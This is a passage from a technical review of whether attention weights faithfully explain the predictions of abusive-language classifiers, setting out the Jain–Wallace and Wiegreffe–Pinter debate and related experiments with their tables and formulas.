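In their experiments, BERT separated toxic from harmless comments better than the recurrent network, with an AUC of 96.1 against 90.9. But highlights from the attention in its last layer scored only 49.1, barely more than highlighting nothing. BERT's weights were thus less plausible than the recurrent network's, so neither model would give a moderation team both the better classification and the more plausible weights.

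Attention also tends to pick out single words. In *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), highlights based on attention found 78 per cent of the toxic passages that were one word long but only 16 per cent of the longer ones in full, because one word took most of the weight. For targeted abuse, such a highlight may show the insult without showing its target. Sometimes attention picks out the wrong word. In an example from *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts*, a comment tells someone not to fret and then insults them with an obscenity, but the largest weight fell on "fret". The paper concludes that the classifier had mistaken "fret" for a sign of abuse, but this assumes that the weight shows what the classifier relied on.

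More recent systems are better at finding abusive passages. In *ToxiTrace* (2026), which compared several methods on Chinese comments, large language models and a smaller model trained for the purpose both did substantially better than picking the tokens with the most attention. In *MUTEX* (2026), a related method for Urdu trains one network to select a few tokens and another to classify the comment from those tokens alone. Trained without marked passages, it reached an F1 of 53.8 per cent, about six points below systems trained with them.

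### Two kinds of attention on tweets

Most of the later work used tweets. In *Context-Aware Attention for Understanding Twitter Abuse*, Chakrabarty and Gupta (2018) argued that a word's importance depends on its context, and that attention with a learned query captures this. In a fuller 2019 paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared two forms of attention on three Twitter datasets and the Wikipedia attacks. Contextual attention uses the learned query v, but what they call self-attention does not. They tried both in a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, and in a stacked network, where a second recurrent layer processes the hidden states of the first.

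The table shows weighted F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores weighted by how common each label is.

| Dataset | Single, self-attention | Single, contextual | Stacked, self-attention | Stacked, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism and sexism, 15,844 tweets | 83.34 | 83.24 | 83.69 | 84.25 |
| Hate speech and offensive language, 25,112 tweets | 89.27 | 89.83 | 89.95 | 91.10 |
| Harassment, 20,362 tweets | 69.18 | 70.01 | 70.57 | 72.75 |
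| Wikipedia attacks, about 115,000 comments | 94.22 | 94.87 | 95.11 | 95.48 |

Contextual attention scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Its largest lead was 2.18 points, on harassment with the stacked network. Weighted F1 can hide changes on rare labels, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also scored individual labels on one test split of two datasets. In the stacked network, contextual attention raised F1 from 74 to 79 for racism, from 73 to 75 for sexism and from 35 to 40 for hate speech. The gain for hate speech is the least certain, because that label covers less than 6 per cent of its dataset and one split contains only a few hundred such tweets.

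They attribute contextual attention's advantage to v, which they say measures each word's importance across the whole training set. To support this, they show test tweets that only contextual attention classified correctly, next to similar tweets from the training data. But the rest of the network learns from the same training data in both versions. A simpler explanation is that self-attention is limited in how far it can concentrate on a few words.

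The comparison shows which form of attention works better, but not whether attention helps, because Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train a version without it. On the harassment data, their best network beat the strongest earlier system they compared it with by about four points (72.7 against 68.6). However, the earlier systems also differed from it in many other ways, and one of those differences could produce a gap that large. When the researchers replaced word vectors trained on Twitter with vectors trained on news and Wikipedia, the network's score fell from 72.75 to 68.78 with its attention layer unchanged.

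The Wikipedia personal attacks data allow a rough comparison with a network that had no attention. The stacked network with contextual attention reached an AUC of 97.44. The plain network of Pavlopoulos and colleagues, which reads in one direction and uses only its last hidden state, had reached 97.71 on essentially the same test data. Neither the extra layers nor the attention seems to have been necessary on that dataset.

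### The word "islam" in two tweets

The best-known illustration from this work is a pair of heat maps. One shows a tweet, labelled neither racist nor sexist, that calls Obama kinder to Islam than later western leaders are likely to be. The word "islam" gets a fairly small weight there. It gets a much larger weight in the other tweet, which is labelled racist and refers to "such a vile religion as islam". Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that the network distinguishes the two uses of the word. A word list could not do so, because it gives "islam" the same score everywhere.

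Length does not explain the difference, since the racist tweet is longer and should spread its weight more thinly. So the network does seem to respond to the word's context. But "islam" is the last word of the racist tweet, and by then the network has processed everything before it, including "vile", so the large weight may reflect the insult as much as the name of the religion. A moderator who saw only "islam" highlighted might well conclude that the classifier flags any mention of Islam.

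Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already denied that attention explains predictions. They propose comparing the most heavily weighted words with the words people would choose, which would again test plausibility.

### Other forms of attention for abuse

Several later designs are meant to make the attention weights more sensitive to context. *Not All Swear Words Are Used Equal* (Jarquín-Vásquez, Montes-y-Gómez and Villaseñor-Pineda, 2020) applies attention to short sequences of words instead of single words, to separate offensive from harmless swearing.

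Safi Samghabadi, Hatami and colleagues (2019), in *Attending the Emotions to Detect Online Abusive Language*, used the text's emotional tone to adjust the attention weights. A separate model predicts which emojis fit the text, and the scoring network receives the five most likely emojis along with each hidden state. The query therefore varies from comment to comment. On questions and answers from the website Curious Cat, the change raised macro F1 from 78.3 to 80.1 per cent. On a dataset of insults it lowered the score slightly, and on the Wikipedia attacks a convolutional network without attention did best, though by an insignificant margin.

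Jarquín-Vásquez, Escalante and Montes-y-Gómez (2021), in *Self-Contextualized Attention for Abusive Language Identification*, combine a learned query with weights between every pair of tokens. Unlike Chakrabarty and colleagues, they also trained their recurrent network without attention. Adding attention with a learned query raised macro F1 by 2.4 to 6.6 points on four Twitter datasets, including from 77.0 to 82.5 on OLID, and the combined form added another 1.1 to 1.8 points. These are the largest gains reported for attention in this group of papers, and they far exceed the variation between test splits. But Jarquín-Vásquez and colleagues do not explain how the network without attention combined its hidden states, so better pooling of any kind might have produced some of the improvement. BERT fine-tuned as a classifier, without the added attention layer, also came within a point of their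 best network on all four datasets.

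## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

Two pairs of researchers tested whether attention weights show what a decision is based on, and both concluded that the weights are a poor guide. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance, then changed the weights to see whether the predictions changed too. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed hidden states from trained classifiers, starting with the most heavily weighted, and counted how many they had to remove before the predicted label changed. Both pairs accept that attention improves performance and dispute only its use as an explanation.

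Designs very close to the ones they tested are still in use. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) applies attention to the hidden states of a two-way recurrent encoder. According to the paper, tokens with higher weights contribute more to the final representation of the text. That follows from how a weighted sum works, but it doesn't show whether those tokens also determine the label.

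### Two conditions for a faithful explanation

Jain and Wallace argue that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. If different weights lead to the same prediction, they explain it just as well as the original weights, and there is no good reason to show a user one set and not the other.

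Jain and Wallace open with a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The network gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention weights highlight "waste", which looks like a sensible reason. But the two researchers also found a set of weights that highlights "was" instead and leaves the output at 0.01. When they shuffled the original weights at random among the words, the output typically moved by only 0.006.

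Their main network is a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that processes the text in both directions, followed by additive attention and a single output layer. For contrast, they trained a much simpler network, which they call "average". It also uses attention weights, but each hidden state depends on only one word. They used seven datasets with two labels each, and several others for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

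### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

For the first condition, they compared the weights with gradient importance and leave-one-out. They computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so a gradient shows how the output would respond to a small change in a word if the word kept its weight. For leave-one-out they measured the change in the output by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

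TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|.

With two labels, this distance is the change in either label's probability. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "abusive" from 0.94 to 0.92, the distance is 0.02.

Each method ranks the words of a text from most to least important. Kendall's tau compares two such rankings by looking at every pair of words. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

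τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A tau of 0.37 means the rankings agree on just over two thirds of the pairs. The table shows the average tau between the attention weights and each of the other measures, with the two labels of each dataset separated by a slash.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | BiLSTM, gradients | Simple network, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out |
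|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Tweets on drug side effects | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
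| Hospital records, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |

In the BiLSTM, the attention weights agree only modestly with either measure, and hardly at all on the sports posts. Agreement is much higher in the simple network, partly because of how the gradient is calculated. With the weights held fixed, a word's gradient in that network is its attention weight multiplied by the effect of its own hidden state, so ranking words by gradient and by weight is bound to give similar results. In the BiLSTM, a word also affects the output through the hidden states at other positions, which have their own weights. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing of words in the encoder causes the weak agreement.

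They concede that how high tau should be is subjective. They also concede that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth for how a network works, so disagreement with them doesn't prove that attention is wrong. However, the two measures agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except on the sentence-pair dataset SNLI.

A further weakness is that tau gives every pair of words the same importance, even pairs of unimportant words. Suppose attention ranks the words of "you are an idiot" in the order "idiot", "you", "are", "an", and gradients rank them "idiot", "an", "are", "you". A moderator would see the same top word highlighted in both cases, but the rankings disagree on three of the six pairs, so tau is 0. Jain and Wallace accept that unimportant words may lower their figures, and that attention may agree with the other measures on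 the few most important words. They reply that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and the agreement in the simple network. The reply has some force, but it isn't conclusive. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure effects on the output, so they may well agree on the order of unimportant words, but there is no particular reason to expect attention to give the same order.

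Later work has made the correlation test look even weaker. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated it with five newer input attribution methods. With a BiLSTM on film reviews, the five agreed fairly well with one another (tau from 0.56 to 0.94) but not with attention (0.20 to 0.25), the same pattern as in 2019. With DistilBERT, a small transformer, the five mostly disagreed with one another too. Apart from two pairs of closely related methods, their tau with each other was only 0.07 to 0.14, slightly lower than with a measure derived from attention (0.13 to 0.25). If low agreement showed that a method was unfaithful, it would count against all of them. In one sentence from a film review, most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average tau was 0.01. Neely and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation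 to judge attention.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, make the same objection and propose a different test. They mask the tokens that a measure rates highest, retrain the network on the masked texts, and repeat. If the measure is faithful, performance should fall further than it does when they mask tokens at random. Using the BiLSTM from the 2019 study and many of its datasets, they found that the most faithful measure varied with the network and the task. Low correlation is therefore a reason to distrust a classifier's attention weights until someone has tested them on that classifier, but it is not proof that they are unfaithful.

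### Changing the weights without changing the prediction

Jain and Wallace tested the second condition without using another measure of importance. They took a trained network, kept its hidden states fixed, and replaced only the attention weights. In the first version of the test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Many texts had one very large weight, which a heat map would show as a single bright word, yet moving that weight to random positions barely affected the prediction.

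In the second version they used an optimisation procedure to look for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. For classification, "almost unchanged" meant a total variation distance of at most 0.01. To measure how different two sets of weights α and β are, they used Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each set with their average, m = (α + β)/2:

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σ_t α_t ln(α_t / m_t) + ½ Σ_t β_t ln(β_t / m_t).

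The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no token has weight in both. On most datasets, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum for many texts. Large original weights made the search slightly harder, but every dataset had texts where a word with a high weight could lose it without meaningfully changing the prediction.

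The structure of the network helps to explain why this is so easy. The output layer multiplies the pooled vector by a vector θ and passes the result through a function σ that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Because the pooled vector is a weighted sum, the output equals

σ(Σ_t α_t s_t), where s_t = θ · h_t.

Each position thus has a score, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores. Suppose a text has three positions with scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 2 and the output is 0.88. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give the same average and output, although the middle word has gone from having most of the weight to having none. The divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.42. Whenever some of the other positions score above the original average and some below it, some weighting of them will reproduce the prediction.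 A long text nearly always has such positions. When the network is very confident, the averages don't have to match, since averages of 5 and 10 both give outputs above 0.99.

Alternative weights exist partly because attention averages many numbers, and how much they count against attention depends on what an explanation has to do. If the highlighted words must be the only ones that could have produced the prediction, the weights clearly fail. But someone might accept an explanation that gives sufficient reasons without giving all of them. In a comment with two insults, moving the weight from one to the other could leave the score unchanged, and either insult would be a fair reason for flagging the comment. Jain and Wallace recognise this possibility, though they would prefer a model to highlight both insults. They also concede that their alternative weights might be very unlikely under the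 trained attention layer, a point that a published reply took up later the same year.

### The diabetes records and explicit slurs

The results differed on the diabetes dataset, where the network reads hospital discharge summaries and predicts whether each record carries the code for diabetes. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. When it predicted no diabetes, the weights could change freely, as on the other datasets. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few tokens almost determine the positive label, so the probability drops when those tokens lose their weight. In the formula above, this would mean that only a few positions have high scores and no mixture of the others can reach the same average.

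The correlation test doesn't show this. Tau between the weights and gradients is lower for the positive records (0.38) than for the negative ones (0.47). A record has 1,858 tokens on average, and if five of them decide the label, only about half a per cent of all pairs include any of the five. Tau can therefore be low even when the attention weights are highest on exactly the right words.

Explicit slurs may resemble the diabetes case, though neither pair of researchers tested a dataset of abusive language. A slur can be almost enough by itself to label a comment abusive, much as the name of a diabetes drug might be enough for a diagnosis. If so, a classifier that put most of its weight on the slur would give a lower score when the weight moved elsewhere, and the highlighted word would be one the decision depended on. This is more likely for the Wikipedia attacks than for the Greek sports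 comments, because the word list that Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested did much better on the Wikipedia data.

There are also reasons to doubt that attention weights explain abuse classifiers' decisions. A comment of 25 tokens is far shorter than a hospital record, so if it contains a slur, a large share of its hidden states are close to the slur and may carry information about it. Moving attention from the slur to a neighbouring word might therefore change the prediction little. Implicit abuse has no decisive word for the weights to highlight. Even where the weights identify an insult, they may not identify its target, which often depends on the grammar of the whole sentence.

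The exception also applied to only one of the two labels. A harmless comment, like a record without diabetes, may contain no particular words that determine its label, in which case the weights would explain little. This matters more to moderators who check the comments the classifier was unsure about than to those who see only flagged comments.

### Removing hidden states in order of weight

Serrano and Smith set attention an easier test. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that go into the attention layer, not whether they identify important words in the input, which the encoder may already have mixed together. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and reran the output layer.

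Serrano and Smith trained 24 networks, six designs on each of four datasets: Yahoo answers on ten topics, IMDB film reviews with ten possible ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five. Average text length ranged from 73 to 395 words across the datasets. Half of the networks used the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues, in which a second attention layer weights whole sentences. For these networks, Serrano and Smith removed sentences. The other half had a single attention layer over words, like most abuse classifiers.

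For the single-layer networks with a two-way recurrent encoder, the table shows the percentage of test texts whose predicted label changed when one hidden state was removed. The gradient is the rate at which the probability of the predicted label changes as that state's attention weight changes. The last column uses the product of gradient and weight.

| Dataset | Random hidden state | Largest weight | Largest gradient | Largest product |
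|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 0.6 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 13.8 |
| IMDB | 0.2 | 14.6 | 11.0 | 18.5 |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Yelp | 0.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 11.0 |

The weights are clearly informative. Removing the hidden state with the largest weight changed the label far more often than removing a random one. It also changed the label more often than removing the state with the largest gradient on three of the four datasets, and in 14 of the 24 networks overall. In the rare cases where removing the random state had the greater effect on the output probabilities, that state's weight was usually close to the largest.

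Serrano and Smith found that removing the hidden state with the largest attention weight left the label unchanged in 85 to 92 per cent of texts. Even when that weight was 0.4 higher than the weight of a randomly chosen hidden state, removing either one often had almost the same effect. They suggest this is partly because texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport may indicate its topic in several places. Comments with a single abusive word contain less repetition than reviews do, so an abuse classifier might change its label more often. Still, a moderator who sees one highlighted word can't assume that the classifier would have allowed the comment without it.

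Next they removed hidden states one at a time until the label changed, using four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of weight and gradient. If attention ranks hidden states well, following its order should change the label after few removals. The attention order usually took fewer removals than random order, but often many more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it took fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it took more. Ordering by the product often took slightly fewer still. Removing only the hidden state ranked first by gradient was no better than removing the one ranked first by attention, so the gradient order's advantage came mostly from texts where several hidden states had to be removed.

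For several combinations of network, dataset and removal order, at least half of the texts kept their label until all or nearly all of their hidden states were removed. Serrano and Smith had expected labels to change much sooner, because with five or ten classes each text had many other labels it could receive. They conclude that the heavily weighted items are often not the real reason for the decision. They add that an explanation made up of hundreds of words would be of little use to a person even if it were correct.

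The first of these conclusions is slightly stronger than the test supports. Removing hidden states shows which ones the prediction needs, but a hidden state can make up most of the weighted sum without being needed. If one with a weight of 0.9 is removed, the remaining weights all become ten times larger, and the label stays the same if those hidden states also point to it. The removed hidden state still contributed to the original decision, even though the others were enough to replace it.

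In networks without an encoder, where each hidden state represents a single word, labels changed after far fewer removals, and the attention order worked at least as well as the gradient order. Removing the top hidden state from such a network changed the label of 27.9 per cent of IMDB reviews and 27.3 per cent of Amazon reviews, but only 6.5 per cent of Yahoo answers. Results for networks whose encoder let each word draw only on its near neighbours fell in between. Jain and Wallace found the same contrast between their BiLSTM and their simple network, which suggests that the weights become less informative as the encoder spreads information across more words.

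Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that a low weight on a word does not prove that the model ignores it, so small weights are no safer to interpret than large ones.

### Which classifiers the results cover

Serrano and Smith used the gradient order only to show that removing fewer hidden states than the attention order requires can often change the label. They do not treat it as the correct order. The ideal comparison would be the smallest set of hidden states whose removal changes the label, but finding it would mean trying every possible combination. They also concede that their definition of importance is strict, because it counts only support for the label the network finally chose. A hidden state might deserve its large weight because it strongly supports a different label. In abuse detection, a friendly phrase in an otherwise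 hostile comment could be an example.

Both pairs of researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of network they tested. Jain and Wallace concentrated on recurrent encoders and a few common forms of attention. They got broadly similar results when they replaced additive attention with the scaled dot product, which transformers use, but they did not test a transformer. Serrano and Smith examined only the final attention layer of each network and note that earlier layers, or the multiple attention heads of a transformer, might behave differently. Neither pair tested systems that generate text, such as those used for translation.

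That last limit matters more for language models than for abuse classifiers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the explanatory value of attention as still contested and notes that most of the earlier tests used encoder models for classification. A recurrent abuse classifier with additive attention is one of these models. The main uncertainty is whether the findings apply to short abusive comments, because the evidence comes from reviews, news, forum posts and medical records, which may contain more signs of a label.

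## The case that attention weights can explain predictions

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argue that changing the attention weights of a trained network, as Jain and Wallace did, does not show that the weights fail to explain its predictions, and they propose four tests that researchers can run on their own networks and datasets. They do not claim that attention weights always explain predictions, and they accept Jain and Wallace's other evidence, that the weights agree only weakly with gradients or leave-one-out.

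### Weights that a network could have learned

Jain and Wallace searched for substitute weights separately for each text, rather than producing them with an attention layer. They therefore found alternative weights for each film review, but no single network that would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that only such a network would provide a rival explanation. In their survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report a stronger version of the objection from Ju and colleagues, who deny that a network with replaced weights counts as a trained model.

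The objection weakens the result but does not refute it. If moving a large weight to a random position barely changes the output, then the output hardly depended on which position had that weight, whether or not the network could have produced the new weights itself.

### Whether an explanation must be unique

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the idea that weights explain a prediction only if no other weights would produce it. They write that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They find it unsurprising that many weightings can give the same output for a long review with only two possible labels. Shuffling the weights did much more damage in question answering on CNN news articles, where there are many possible answers. Most abuse classifiers have only a few labels, so alternative weights should be easy to find there too, although a comment of 25 tokens allows fewer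 alternatives than a long review.

One sufficient reason for a decision may satisfy a moderator but not an auditor. Suppose a comment contains a slur and the name of a religion, and either alone would be enough for the classifier to flag it. An auditor checking the classifier for bias against that religion would learn nothing from a highlight on the slur. The auditor needs something closer to the complete set of reasons that Jain and Wallace ask for.

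*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses the argument that several explanations can be true at once to justify showing which sentences of a legal case received the most attention. It also removes those sentences to see whether the prediction changes. Some such test is necessary, because the argument only answers one objection to the weights and is not evidence that they explain the prediction correctly.

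### Does the task need attention?

In their first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the BiLSTM from the earlier study with every attention weight fixed at the same value. They argue that if the network does as well without learned attention weights, there is no point in using those weights to explain its predictions. The table shows F1 on the positive label.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Difference |
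|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

They dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups as unsuitable for settling the question and kept SST as a borderline case. The distinction between SST and 20 Newsgroups is weak, since SST lost only 0.001 more and the 20 Newsgroups test set has just 334 posts.

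Leaving out 20 Newsgroups and AG News removes the earlier study's most striking figures, because agreement between attention weights and gradients was by far the weakest on 20 Newsgroups. But agreement on AG News was about the same as on the datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter kept, so the inclusion of tasks that didn't need attention can't explain the modest correlations.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues had in effect run this test on abusive language in 2017, and equal weights did worse than learned attention on both the Greek and the Wikipedia comments. By this standard abuse detection does need attention, but they did not tune the equal-weight network, so their results may exaggerate how much.

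### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can end up with different attention weights, because training starts from random values. For their second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks from different random starting points and measured how much their attention weights differed. This gives a baseline for judging how unusual Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are.

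The weights stayed much the same from run to run on SST, but on the diabetes dataset they varied widely for records without a diabetes code. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this makes the earlier result for those records less impressive, since ordinary retraining also produces very different weights. But the same finding could count against attention as an explanation. If a moderation team retrained its classifier and the highlights on harmless comments moved to other words while the scores stayed the same, moderators would have little reason to trust either set of highlights.

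### Lending the weights to a simpler network

The third test uses a network that processes each word in isolation and then takes a weighted sum. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it with equal weights, with weights it learned itself, and with weights copied from the trained BiLSTM. The figures are again F1 on the positive label.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Its own learned weights | Weights from the BiLSTM |
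|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked best on all four datasets. With them, the simple network beat the BiLSTM with equal weights, most clearly on diabetes (0.753 against 0.706). So the weights tend to fall on words that help to predict the label, even for a network that processes each word without the surrounding words.

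This is weaker evidence that the weights are faithful to the BiLSTM. A word can help predict the label even if the BiLSTM did not rely on it. The BiLSTM also computed its weights after processing the whole text, so the weights could have carried some information about its prediction. For instance, it could have given more weight to words of praise in reviews that it was going to classify as positive.

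### Training a network to attend elsewhere

The fourth test meets the objection about weights that no network had learned. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the original while giving its weight to different words. For each text, training minimises

TVD(p_a, p_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b).

Here p_a and p_b are the output probabilities of the adversary and the original, and α_a and α_b are their attention weights. TVD is the total variation distance from the earlier study, and KL(α_a ‖ α_b) = Σ_t α_a,t ln(α_a,t / α_b,t) grows as the two sets of weights differ more. λ sets the size of the reward for different weights relative to the penalty for different predictions.

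The results partly confirm Jain and Wallace's findings. On IMDB, one adversary's weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its F1 was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and its output probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average. On SST, the weights could also change almost without limit with little effect on performance. On the diabetes records, they could change less before performance fell. An adversary with a divergence of 0.409 still matched the original's F1 of 0.775, but at a divergence of 0.646, F1 fell to 0.690, lower than with equal weights.

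Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think the text-by-text search greatly exaggerates how easy it is. For the same change in predictions, the search found weights much further from the originals than any adversary did. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the adversary still spread its weight over several.

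Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights of strongly divergent adversaries in the simple network. F1 fell to 0.503 on diabetes, 0.592 on SST and 0.700 on IMDB, the last two far below the scores with equal weights. The adversary's weights worked as well as the original's only on anaemia, perhaps because they had diverged less there. They conclude that the alternatives are not equally good explanations, since the original weights contain useful information that the adversary's lack.

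Another possibility is that the adversary's encoder, which was trained along with its attention layer, copied the information about "brilliant" into the hidden state at a neighbouring word, and the attention layer put the weight there. The adversary's weights would then correctly show which hidden states it used, but they would be useless to a network that processes the neighbouring word without its context.

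Counting an adversary as evidence against attention also requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful, because two moderators can reject the same comments for different reasons, and presumably two networks can too. Each network's weights might then be faithful to that network. The text-by-text search depends more on Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption, that a single model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs.

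### Classifying one text or comparing two

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, think the two sides can be reconciled by looking at the task. When a network classifies a single text with a fixed query, each score depends only on its own hidden state. They describe this as a gate, a component that lets more or less of each hidden state through. When a network compares two texts, such as a passage and a question about it, the score also depends on the second text:

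e_j = vᵀ tanh(W_1 h_j + W_2 g),

where g is the last hidden state of the second text. The same word in the passage can now get a large weight for one question and a small weight for another.

To see how much the attention weights matter in each case, they trained networks with equal weights from the start. They also trained networks normally, then made the weights equal or shuffled them. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, or the change in BLEU for translation.

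| Task | Score with learned weights | Equal from the start | Made equal after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text: SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| One text: IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| One text: AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| One text: Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Two texts: does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
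| Two texts: questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. For IMDB reviews, people judged them relevant in 84 per cent of cases. When the weights were shuffled, that figure fell to 12 per cent, but the network's accuracy fell only from 91 to 84 per cent. In a simple question-answering task, shuffling the weights cut accuracy from 98 to 24 per cent. They conclude that attention weights reflect the reasons for a prediction when a network compares two texts, but not when it classifies a single text.

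The contrast has a simpler cause than they suggest. In their networks for two texts, the final layer receives only the weighted sum of the first text's hidden states, so the second text can affect the answer only through the weights. With equal weights, the network has to decide whether one sentence follows from another without any information about one of them. Its accuracy on SNLI drops to 33.9 per cent, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. These networks need the weights, but it doesn't follow that the words with the largest weights are the reasons for the answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) cites a finding by Ding and colleagues that, even in translation, input attribution matched up corresponding words better than attention did.

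Calling the layer a gate doesn't show that its weights are uninformative, since a gate still determines how much each hidden state contributes. On IMDB, a network trained with equal weights scored only 0.8 points lower than one trained with attention, but the network trained with attention lost 6.3 points when its weights were made equal. It had come to depend on its weights, although the task could be done almost as well without them. This is also a problem for Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, which shows whether a task needs attention, not whether a particular trained network uses it.

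Abuse detection usually means classifying one comment, so it belongs with the tasks where Vashishth and colleagues expect the weights to explain least. A classifier that uses the previous comment to weight the words of a reply would belong with the tasks that compare two texts, where they expect the weights to explain more. Transformers are an exception because each token has its own query. In BERT, shuffling the weights lowered accuracy substantially even on single texts. BERT's performance therefore depends on its attention, but that isn't evidence that a heat map of one layer would identify the right words.

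### Attention and causes

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, agree with Jain and Wallace's conclusion but not their argument. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which a researcher shows that A causes C by changing A and watching C while holding constant anything else that affects C. Woodward calls such a change surgical. Grimsley and colleagues argue that surgical changes to attention are impossible because the attention layer is part of a large system whose other variables nobody can hold constant. They conclude that experiments on the weights cannot establish that attention causes a prediction, so attention cannot provide a causal explanation. They say it can at most give people a feeling of understanding, and call apparently causal stories of this kind "causal fake news".

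This argument seems too strong. Jain and Wallace held the hidden states and the output layer constant while they changed the weights, and nothing else affects the output, so their experiment looks surgical in Woodward's sense. Grimsley and colleagues believe that Wiegreffe and Pinter had already implicitly made the same point as them, but the two objections conflict, because Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the experiment changed only the weights, which is what a surgical change requires.

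The argument is stronger for words than for attention weights. A word affects the output through both the hidden states and the weights, so changing only the weights reveals little about the word's whole effect. Leave-one-out tests that whole effect by removing the word, and the impossibility that Grimsley and colleagues describe doesn't apply to that test.

Grimsley and colleagues recommend looking for explanations that don't cite causes, such as mathematical ones. Their example is the Königsberg bridge puzzle, in which the layout of the bridges makes it impossible to cross each one exactly once. Such an explanation might clarify why a kind of network behaves as it does, but a moderator wants to know why the classifier flagged a particular comment.

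### Degrees of faithfulness

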